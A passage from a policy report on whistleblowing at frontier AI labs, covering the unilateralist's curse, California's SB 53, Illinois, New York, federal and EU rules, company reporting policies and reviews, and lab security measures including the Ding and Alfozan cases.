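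Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They can share information and reasoning before anyone acts, or defer to a vote, a law or an institution. Each person can also set a higher standard for acting by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because only then does one person's decision make the difference. In one version of the model, an individual should act only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could.

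The letter's anonymous process would do some of this, because directors, regulators and independent experts would all consider the evidence before anyone published it. But Bostrom and colleagues admit that the institution people defer to can be biased, and a board that profits from a launch may be. They also note that the curse works in reverse when any one person can block an action. If a report must pass five managers to reach the board, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly stopping it, there is a 41% chance that the board never sees it.

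Ellsberg is the hardest case for the principle that Bostrom and colleagues propose. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably opposed a leak, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. They reply that people may remember successful acts of defiance better than failures, and that it might be right to include outsiders in the imagined vote. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse could have been good for humanity overall, if other pressures were already making people too reluctant to act alone.

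A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that those pressures are still strong, citing loyalty to friends, civil lawsuits and the loss of funding or promotion. Staff at AI labs face most of these and also risk unusually large financial losses. This is a good reason to doubt that the labs have too many whistleblowers, but it does not make a mistaken disclosure less harmful.

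Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that institutions often already control the curse. For example, a researcher can advance a doubtful drug candidate because later trials are meant to find its side effects. He thought individuals needed to take the most care when disasters are rare, regulation is weak and the technology is new, and he said future AI combines all three. That counts against an employee who publishes alone. But Armstrong also applied the argument to large technology companies that release products to many people at once. If several labs could launch a dangerous model, the one most optimistic about its safety is likely to launch first, and a warning from its staff may be one of the few checks on that mistake.

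### When colleagues judge alike

The 64% figure assumes that the 20 people decide independently. In practice, colleagues read the same test report, trust the same senior researchers and talk to one another. In the extreme case, all 20 would always reach the same decision, and the group would be no more likely to publish than a single person. If they formed four teams of five whose members always agreed, the chance of publication would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

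| How the 20 people decide | Chance that someone publishes, at 5% each | At 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | 18% |
| In four teams that each think alike | 19% | 4% |
| All alike | 5% | 1% |

Shared judgement therefore weakens the curse, but it makes a justified warning less likely by the same amount. A lab whose staff think alike faces less risk from a rogue employee than Achiam suggested. It is also more likely to miss a danger, because nobody there thinks differently enough to notice it.

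Correlation between colleagues' judgments also affects how much an employee should infer from their silence. If 19 people studied a result independently and all decided against publishing, their agreement is strong evidence that publication would be a mistake. But if they all relied on one manager's reassurance, their agreement is worth little more than the manager's opinion. A commenter on the forum essay made a similar point about a population that takes its views from a single guru, and advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". In a lab, that would mean staff form their own opinions of a test before discussing what to do about it.

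Employees' fears are also correlated. When a company dismisses one employee for a disclosure, all the others hear of it, and the chance that each of them would publish may drop from 5% to 1%.

### A suppressed test result

The safety tester in the earlier hypothetical had a four-page memo describing a model's dangerous help with a virus, the wording that produced it, her managers' decision to keep the launch date, and the architecture of a later model. Suppose she now reports the result through a hotline that reaches only the board. Two weeks later, she has had no answer, and the launch is a week away.

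The fourth principle would let her publish, because the hotline does not reach a regulator or an independent organisation. In Britain, she could rely on her earlier report under section 43G or on the exceptional seriousness of the danger under section 43H, though a tribunal might ask why she had not gone to an official body first. The EU directive would let her skip the waiting period if the launch would breach a law the directive covers. De George would permit publication if two weeks of silence from the board counts as exhausting the company's channels. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would not protect a disclosure to the press.

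Her statement could be short:

> On 3 March, my team tested whether the company's next model could help someone make a biological weapon. In repeated tests, it gave help that is a reason to delay a launch under the company's published safety rules. I told my managers on 5 March and the board on 12 March. The company still plans to launch on 2 April. I have given the full results to a government agency. I ask the company to wait until independent experts have repeated the tests.

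The statement describes the danger, who knew about it and what could still be done. It leaves out the request, the model's answer and the name of the virus. It also omits that a small change in wording was enough, because that would show an attacker where to start. The page on architecture has nothing to do with the danger, so she should not give it to anyone.

The company could deny her account, and readers could not check it. *A justification of whistleblowing* argues that a well-intentioned disclosure is justified only if it is also informative, truthful and supported by evidence. Here the evidence is too dangerous to print. The agency could examine the memo in private and confirm that the result was real. She could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the memo and a long random string. Anyone who later received both could recompute the code and confirm that she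 had not altered the memo since. The hash would not reveal the text or show that the test was sound.

Attackers would learn from even this statement that the model can be made to help them. Before the launch, they can do little with this fact because outsiders cannot use the model, and the company still has time to repair the fault. After the launch, the same statement would lead some of them to look for the wording. A waiting period that runs past the launch date would therefore make her warning less useful and more dangerous.

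## What laws and company policies adopted from the letter, 2024 to 2026

No law or company policy written since June 2024 adopts all four principles of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Lawmakers and companies mostly adopted the anonymous process for reporting concerns, but left out the independent organisation that the signatories wanted to receive reports as well. Some of the new laws also protect people who warn of dangers when no law has been broken. In the United States, though, none of the new laws reliably protects people who give confidential information to a newspaper.

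### California's two bills

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, less than three months after the letter. The final text protected employees who told the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, even if the developer had broken no law. It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks. Either official could publish a complaint if doing so served the public interest, so a warning could have reached the public without a leak.

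Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The law firm Fisher Phillips recalled criticism of its "heavy-handed mandates". Newsom's main complaint was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. His veto message did not object to the whistleblower provisions.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which had passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" for making certain reports, or from using contracts or policies to prevent those reports. In AGORA's copy of the act, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The safety tester in the earlier hypothetical would qualify, but a product engineer who saw her results in a meeting probably would not. The definition does not mention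 contractors or former employees, although most of the letter's signatories had already left their companies.

An engineer whose job is to prevent the theft of model weights is probably a covered employee, because the act's whistleblower provisions cover a theft that hurts someone or causes damage to or loss of property. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as such a loss. The act's rules on incident reporting are narrower and cover a theft only if someone is hurt.

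A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though the act requires that office to accept incident reports from the public. An employee who reported to that office would have to rely for protection on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which requires a suspected breach of law.

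The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The tester could therefore take her first and third pages to the Attorney General even if no law forbids the launch. A colleague who found that a chatbot encouraged suicidal users could not rely on this ground, even if more than 50 of them died, because the deaths would be separate incidents.

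The other ground, which may matter more in practice, is that the developer has broken SB 53 itself. Large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and make no materially false statements about it. This makes a company's own safety rules enforceable, so an employee who reports a breach of them is reporting a breach of law. Staff who are not covered employees can also report such breaches under section 1102.5, which the act leaves intact.

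This partly answers Jacob Hilton's complaint about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, since an employee who sees the company break it can now tell the Attorney General. But the company writes the framework, so staff will have few breaches to report if it promises little. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo would also have been more likely to qualify for protection under these rules. If he had told directors that OpenAI's protection of its weights fell short of its published framework, he would have been reporting a breach of law. But he was just as worried about algorithmic secrets, which SB 53 does not require a framework to cover.

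Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. This comes close to the part of the letter's second principle that concerns the board. But the act does not require that staff be able to verify the process is anonymous, and a report filed two weeks before a launch might not reach the directors until two months after the launch.

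An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under the same contributing-factor test that applies to section 1102.5. A court can award legal fees and order temporary relief, which the company cannot suspend by appealing. Luskin (2025) argued in Tech Policy Press that the act fell short on whistleblower protection, but welcomed its secure channel and the duty to post employees' rights at work. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised annual figures on reports from covered employees, which should give the first public evidence of whether these employees use the law.

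### Illinois and New York

Illinois copied much of this wording in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act's requirements for an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries match those in California's SB 53 almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) wrongly presents them as an improvement on California's law.

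Illinois adds its emergency management agency to the list of permitted recipients, but its act omits SB 53's provisions on legal fees, the burden of proof and temporary court orders. It also gives employees no right to sue for violations of the act, so they would have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act. Large developers do not have to publish or follow a safety framework in Illinois until 2028, so until then a breach of the framework would not by itself violate the act.

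New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier developers, has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted. The omission matters less because, since 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected current and former employees, and some contractors, who tell a supervisor or public body about a danger to public health or safety. The employee must reasonably believe that the danger is substantial and specific, but it does not have to involve illegal conduct or threaten 50 people at once. A New York employee who reported the suicidal users might well have protection that a Californian would lack.

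### The federal bill

The proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would apply across the United States. Senators including Chuck Grassley and Brian Schatz, who had both questioned OpenAI about its agreements, introduced it on 15 May 2025. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, where it remained in mid-July 2026, according to PolicySoup, a website that tracks legislation. There is no sign that Congress has passed it since.

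PolicySoup's summary of the bill, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, says it would protect employees and independent contractors who report inside the company or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. They could report breaches of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. The bill separately covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board was about almost exactly that, so the bill would probably have protected it whether or not OpenAI had broken a law.

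Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, judged that the bill met most of the standards for strong whistleblower legislation, but warned that it might not protect evaluators whom developers contract to test their models, or employees who report breaches of state AI laws. The second gap would matter because the main American rules on frontier safety are state laws. The bill also does not require companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

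### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. An employee in Dublin or Paris who reports that a developer has failed to assess or reduce a model's systemic risks, as the act requires, can claim the directive's protection against retaliation. Former employees, contractors and job applicants can claim it too.

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer the office's follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. It is the official channel closest to what the letter's signatories wanted, because reports go directly to a regulator with AI specialists and powers over the most capable models.

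Someone in San Francisco can also use the channel but may have little protection afterwards. A European court would struggle to reinstate a researcher whom a Californian company dismissed in California. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General and federal authorities, but not to officials in Brussels, and section 1102.5 does not cover a suspected breach of purely European law.

### What the companies promise

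OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other frontier developer. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised it for lacking specific guarantees and for routing reports through the company's lawyers, who would also defend the company against any claim. OpenAI later replaced the policy with the 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which puts a compliance team in charge.

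The new policy covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, which is far wider than the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53. Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line. OpenAI promises that it cannot obtain the metadata that would identify them, but mentions no outside inspection that would let staff check this. Staff may also go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. The policy seems to allow reports to the EU's AI Office, so on paper it gives Californian staff a reporting option that California law does not.

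However, OpenAI treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. It investigates a misconduct report, acknowledges it within about two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It reviews a safety concern without a formal investigation, and promises only to follow up and to tell the employee when the review has finished. The review checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it may find that they are. If the tester's managers and directors had read her results and kept the launch date, OpenAI could close her report without deciding whether they were right.

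OpenAI's policy also lists "media leaks" and other unauthorised disclosures to third parties as examples of misconduct. Outside the EU, it makes no exception for disclosures made after other channels have failed, contrary to the letter's fourth principle.

Anthropic's published policy covers a narrower subject, suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic has not published. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has reviewed both companies' policies. It says that Anthropic's staff report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service, and that people at research partners and evaluation organisations seem to be able to use it too. Anthropic posted an update to its published policy on 24 March 2026.

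The channel is for reporting breaches of the scaling policy, so its value depends on how much the company promises in that policy. Once a company drops a commitment to pause, employees can no longer report a failure to pause as a breach. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

Anthropic did more to adopt the letter's first principle. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would not enforce old non-disparagement agreements against people who raised safety concerns. In the version of its scaling policy published that October, the company promised not to use such agreements to discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and not to keep the agreements secret.

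Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by January 2026. In July 2025, xAI reported in the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that it had a private policy, which applied only to its own employees. Staff at all three companies may have good internal protection, but job applicants and outside experts cannot check that protection before they need it.

### What independent reviewers found

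With help from lawyers and whistleblowing scholars, AIWI assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy against Transparency International's best-practice principles and the EU directive, then sent the company its findings. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, published on 27 January 2026, found that the revised policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was under way before it received the findings.

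AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier company, but noted that it does not commit OpenAI to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. The policy also does not explain how staff can appeal or whether they could enforce it in court. OpenAI may follow the statute without mentioning it, and is bound by it either way, but employees deciding whether to trust the channel have only the policy to judge by.

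AIWI advised staff to see a lawyer before reporting anything serious, even internally. It cited research by Stephen Kohn and others, which found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This figure does not show that internal reports are riskier, because most employees go to a manager first, and internal reports would therefore account for most cases even if every kind of report carried the same risk.

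A separate comparison, AIWI's *AI Companies*, rates transparency rather than quality. All six companies it covers disclose some information about their whistleblowing arrangements, but only OpenAI receives credit for making its policy and system public, and none publishes outcomes. According to The Information, one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies.

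The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, covers nine companies in its index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, including answers to a survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing. On governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Of these five companies, only xAI did not return the survey.

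Three of the four indicators behind these scores concern whistleblowing (the policy's transparency, its quality and the company's record), and the fourth is the company's structure and mandate. Each reviewer also chose how much weight to give each indicator. This may be why Anthropic finished ahead of OpenAI, whose policy is more complete. One of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, had endorsed the letter, and the institute campaigns on AI risk, so a sceptical reader might expect the panel to be strict.

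The reviewers found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Meta employees would probably learn more from how the company treated its last critic than from the policy.

### The principles compared

The table compares the laws and policies with the letter's four principles. "Officials" means regulators or other public authorities.

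| Law or policy | No penalty for criticism about risk | Anonymous process to board, regulators and an independent body | Freedom to raise concerns in public without revealing secrets | Publication of confidential information as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | No | Internal channel; protected reports to officials; no independent body | No | No |
| SB 53, California | No | Internal channel that reaches directors; protected reports to officials; no independent body | No | No |
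| Federal bill (not passed) | No | No channel required; protected reports to officials | No | No |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Only for protected reports of breaches | Internal channels, not always anonymous; anonymous channel to the AI Office; no independent body | Only for protected reports of breaches | Yes, for breaches of EU law, on conditions |
| RAISE Act, New York | No | No | No | No |
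| SB 315, Illinois (from 2027) | No | As in California | Perhaps, for breaches of the act | Perhaps, for breaches of the act |
| OpenAI | Withdrew most non-disparagement terms in 2024 | Anonymous line that may reach a board committee; reports to officials allowed; no independent body | Policy protects internal debate | No, except where EU law requires it |
| Anthropic | Promised in 2024 for safety concerns | Anonymous line for breaches of its scaling policy; no independent body | Promised in 2024 for safety concerns | No published promise |
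| Google DeepMind | No published policy | No published policy | No published policy | No published policy |
| Meta | Reviewers criticised its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement | No published policy | No published policy | No published policy |
| xAI | No published policy | No published policy | No published policy | No published policy |

### Disclosures to the public

Among these measures, only EU law clearly protects disclosure to the public, and only under the conditions in Article 15 of the directive. OpenAI summarises those conditions in an appendix to its policy for staff in the EU, but slightly more narrowly than the law. Under Article 15, people can go public if an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because it is colluding with the company. The appendix mentions the risk that someone will conceal evidence, but not this wider ground. An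 employee who relied on the appendix might stay silent when the law would protect them.

The EU's code of practice for the most capable models may go a little further. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is a company not retaliating against people for "publishing or providing" information about systemic risks to competent authorities. It is unclear whether "publishing" means to the public or only to those authorities. Either way, this is an example of good practice in a voluntary code, so it would be a weak basis for a lawsuit.

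Illinois might protect disclosures to the public. SB 315 adds a sentence to the state's general Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against any employee for "disclosing or threatening to disclose in good faith any violation" of the new AI act. Three earlier subsections of the same provision name the recipients they cover, such as a government agency or a supervisor, but the new one doesn't. A court could conclude that the legislature left recipients out deliberately and that the law therefore protects an employee who takes a violation to a newspaper.

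SB 315 also forbids developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from making any disclosure the Whistleblower Act protects. If that protection extends to disclosures to reporters, a confidentiality agreement could no longer stop a safety tester in Chicago from telling a reporter that her company had lied about a model's catastrophic risk, since a materially false statement of that kind violates SB 315.

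There are good reasons to doubt this reading. The new sentence refers to "any violation", while the earlier subsections protect an employee who believes in good faith that the employer has broken the law, so a court might require an actual violation. A court might also hesitate to infer such a large change from a missing list, particularly when the AI act has a careful list of its own. And a truthful company could launch a dangerous model without violating the act, and then the sentence would not help. The sentence is not yet in force, so no court has interpreted it, and an employee would be unwise to rely on this reading until one does.

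The other American measures do not protect disclosures to the public. SB 53 and the federal bill list the people an employee may tell, and journalists are not among them. Anthropic's 2024 promise covers public criticism, but not the release of confidential information. A tester in California who published even the short statement in the earlier example would still depend on her employer choosing not to act against her.

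### Disclosures to an outside safety organisation

No law or published company policy in the table names a private safety organisation, such as METR, as a place where staff may take confidential concerns. The Illinois sentence would cover such an organisation if it covers every recipient. Under EU law, the conditions an employee must meet depend on whether contacting the organisation counts as public disclosure. The directive defines public disclosure as making information available in the public domain, which a confidential message to one organisation does not obviously do. However, OpenAI's appendix lists civil society organisations as an example of who might receive a public disclosure. On that reading, an employee who confidentially asked METR for a second opinion would have to meet the same strict conditions as one who went to a newspaper.

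This is odd, because a private consultation usually does much less harm than publication. It can also prevent a mistaken disclosure, since outside experts may see that the employee has misread a test. The signatories wanted an independent organisation partly for its expertise, and a state attorney general's office is unlikely to have much experience judging biological safety tests.

AIWI offers a partial substitute called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. This works for general questions, such as how worrying a certain kind of result would be, but less well when the answer depends on the details of the test. Federal trade secret law also lets an employee show the material to a lawyer in confidence, but few employment lawyers could assess it.

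Legislators could solve this without letting staff tell just anyone. Britain keeps a list of "prescribed persons", and workers who report to them get nearly the same protection as those who report to their employer. Most are public bodies, but the list includes a children's charity, the NSPCC. A legislature could name an AI evaluation organisation in the same way and require it to keep what it receives confidential.

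### The case against wider protection

An employer can fairly object that a standard such as "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for AI. Engineers can agree on when a bridge is unsafe far more easily than on how much a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI rightly warns its staff that safety concerns "can be subject to good faith disagreements". If the law protects one side of every such disagreement, managers may avoid disciplining anyone who has objected to a launch. Vagueness also harms employees, who cannot tell beforehand whether the law will protect them. Even with SB 53's specific figure of 50 casualties, a tester must still predict what strangers will do with a model.

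A law can reduce this problem by protecting reports that a company has broken its own published rules, as SB 53 does, because such reports are easier to check. Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors each year to examine their compliance. Neither approach helps with a danger that the company did not anticipate in its rules.

The risk of exposing trade secrets is a stronger objection, but mainly to publication. Once a newspaper prints a training method, no court can make it secret again. A report to the Attorney General carries much less risk. SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests, and officials must consider trade secrets before they pass a report on to another agency. Reporting to a private safety organisation would carry a level of risk between the two. The organisation could promise confidentiality, but its staff may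 later join rival developers, and its security may be weaker than the company's.

This objection does not justify all the limits in SB 53. A contractor or product engineer who reports a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General puts trade secrets at no greater risk than a safety tester who reports the same facts. The state could protect contractors and product engineers too without making anything public, though it would need staff to read the additional reports, some of them from people who understood the tests poorly.

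The last worry is that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file an alarming report in bad faith, then call the dismissal retaliation. If the report played any part in the dismissal, SB 53's contributing-factor test puts the burden of proof on the company. Some companies would settle a weak claim rather than open their safety records to a court.

The act has some safeguards against this. The employee needs reasonable cause for the belief, and a temporary court order cannot stop a company from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct. A company that documents poor performance before any report arrives should usually be able to defend itself. The anonymous channel also makes a tactical report harder, because a manager who does not know who filed a report cannot have dismissed that person for it. For the same reason, honest employees may also have to give up their anonymity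 before they can claim the law's protection, unless the company already knows or guesses who made the report.

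## How labs tightened security after 2024

From 2024, OpenAI and its rivals closed off their most valuable projects, restricted their networks and vetted employees more carefully. This meant fewer staff would see a danger, at a time when legislators were giving more staff the right to report one. The measures addressed a worry that Leopold Aschenbrenner had raised with OpenAI's board in 2023, that foreign actors could steal model weights and algorithmic secrets. A jury has since convicted a Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets, which shows that insiders can do it, but nobody has publicly shown that a foreign state has stolen a leading lab's weights.

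### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for this kind of security comes from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many involve little or no hacking, such as bribing an employee, getting a spy hired or planting a device in the office. They also sorted attackers into five categories by their people, time and money, and defined a security level to match each.

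| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
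| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

To decide which defences each level needs, the experts scored every attack method from 1 to 5 for how likely one attempt by each category of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company. A defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker categories of attacker but higher for states, so a company aiming only for level 3 does not need to defend against them. The scores are rough summaries of opinion, and the experts disagreed most about what states can do.

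At level 3, staff use a model through interfaces that do not let them copy its weights. RAND thought no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write down what a level 5 system would need.

### Where developers place themselves

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. Its February 2025 safety framework recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. These levels are targets for when models reach those capabilities and do not describe the company's present security.

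Anthropic describes its security in its own terms. In May 2025, it introduced protections meant to stop most non-state attackers from stealing weights, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state operations aimed specifically at the company. In August 2025, xAI said its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker. OpenAI has not rated itself on RAND's scale, but it signed the EU's code of practice, as did Anthropic and Google, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code's description of the attackers that signatories must withstand closely matches RAND's third category.

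Most leading developers therefore aim for about level 3, and no company claims in these documents that it could stop a determined state. The documents are all the companies' own accounts. Anthropic's exception for some insiders is a significant gap, because RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a major risk, and the two best-documented criminal cases each involve an insider.

### The theft from Google

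Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account, according to trial evidence reported in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. According to the indictment, he pasted text from source files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

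Meanwhile, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founding another. He circulated a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also had an intern use his badge so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China.

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A new indictment in February 2025 raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. For espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google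 engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quoted the judge's reasoning that no rational jury could conclude beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did not apply to a government-backed talent programme in China until late 2023, months after the period the judge was considering.

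The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him. In *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, Hess (2026) described the entities as apparent beneficiaries of the theft. The government can impose sanctions without a criminal conviction, so they do not revive the espionage case.

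### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reported that OpenAI used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

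He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. The October indictment does not charge him with trade secret theft or espionage. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* acknowledged this, but its headline treats the bugging as proven when no court has yet decided whether he planted the device.

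CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes a memorandum in which prosecutors allege that Alfozan installed the recorder on 28 September, after using his wife's chatbot account to research how to build it and encrypt its memory card. They also say that a member of the Saudi royal family had urged him over WhatsApp to join an AI initiative in the kingdom, and that he agreed to go once his OpenAI stock had vested. Agents arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh.

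His lawyers deny any special or covert ties to the Saudi government. They also point out that he had an interview for US citizenship in November, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

The case for a foreign plot weakened in November, when prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, taken trade secrets unlawfully or worked for another country. But at a bail hearing on 24 November, they said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse told the court, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", and ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* gave 20 January as the trial date,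 though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

The prosecutors' two statements are compatible, because a person can possess a trade secret without having stolen it. The purpose of the recordings remains unclear. In October, prosecutors suggested that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. He allegedly uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, and that account's sharing records might show whether anyone else received them.

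OpenAI said it had no indication that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). But executives discuss research and plans in meetings, so a recording could still have revealed valuable secrets.

### How far the cases support the warning

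Ding's conviction supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a leading AI company could lose important technical secrets without noticing. It does not show that China's government was behind the theft. It also provides little evidence about OpenAI's security in 2023, because Ding worked for Google and took the designs of its computing systems, not a model.

RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The models were Meta's LLaMA and an early model from the French company Mistral. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in.

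No state theft is known, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Aschenbrenner may have been right about foreign theft, but the public record cannot confirm it.

### Closed projects, networks and vetting

OpenAI's best-known new measure was "information tenting", which the Financial Times described in July 2025. While the company was developing its reasoning model o1, staff had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also kept some technology on offline computers, controlled access to certain rooms with fingerprint scans and blocked unapproved outside connections. The newspaper reported that OpenAI sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival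 model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tenting would not have prevented distillation, because anyone can collect answers from a public product.

Anthropic's May 2025 protections required two people to approve certain access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The speed limits work because the weights are large. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. The same limit would barely delay a page describing the model's architecture.

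In June 2024, the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI were screening staff and recruits more closely because of fears about Chinese espionage. Hiring checks might not have caught Ding, who allegedly began talks with a Chinese start-up about three years after joining Google, or Alfozan, who had no criminal record and had studied at MIT. Continued monitoring is more likely to catch such people, but it also collects information about employees who have done nothing wrong. If managers treat nationality as a warning sign, they may break discrimination law.

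Labs have also become more guarded about publishing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that researchers found it harder to get approval to publish. Such restrictions make it harder for rivals to copy a lab's work and for independent researchers to check it.

### What compartments cost

A compartment is a project open only to named staff. Its members use their own code repositories and message channels, and a manager must approve each new member. A company can also split one method between several compartments so that few people know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues called this the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems.

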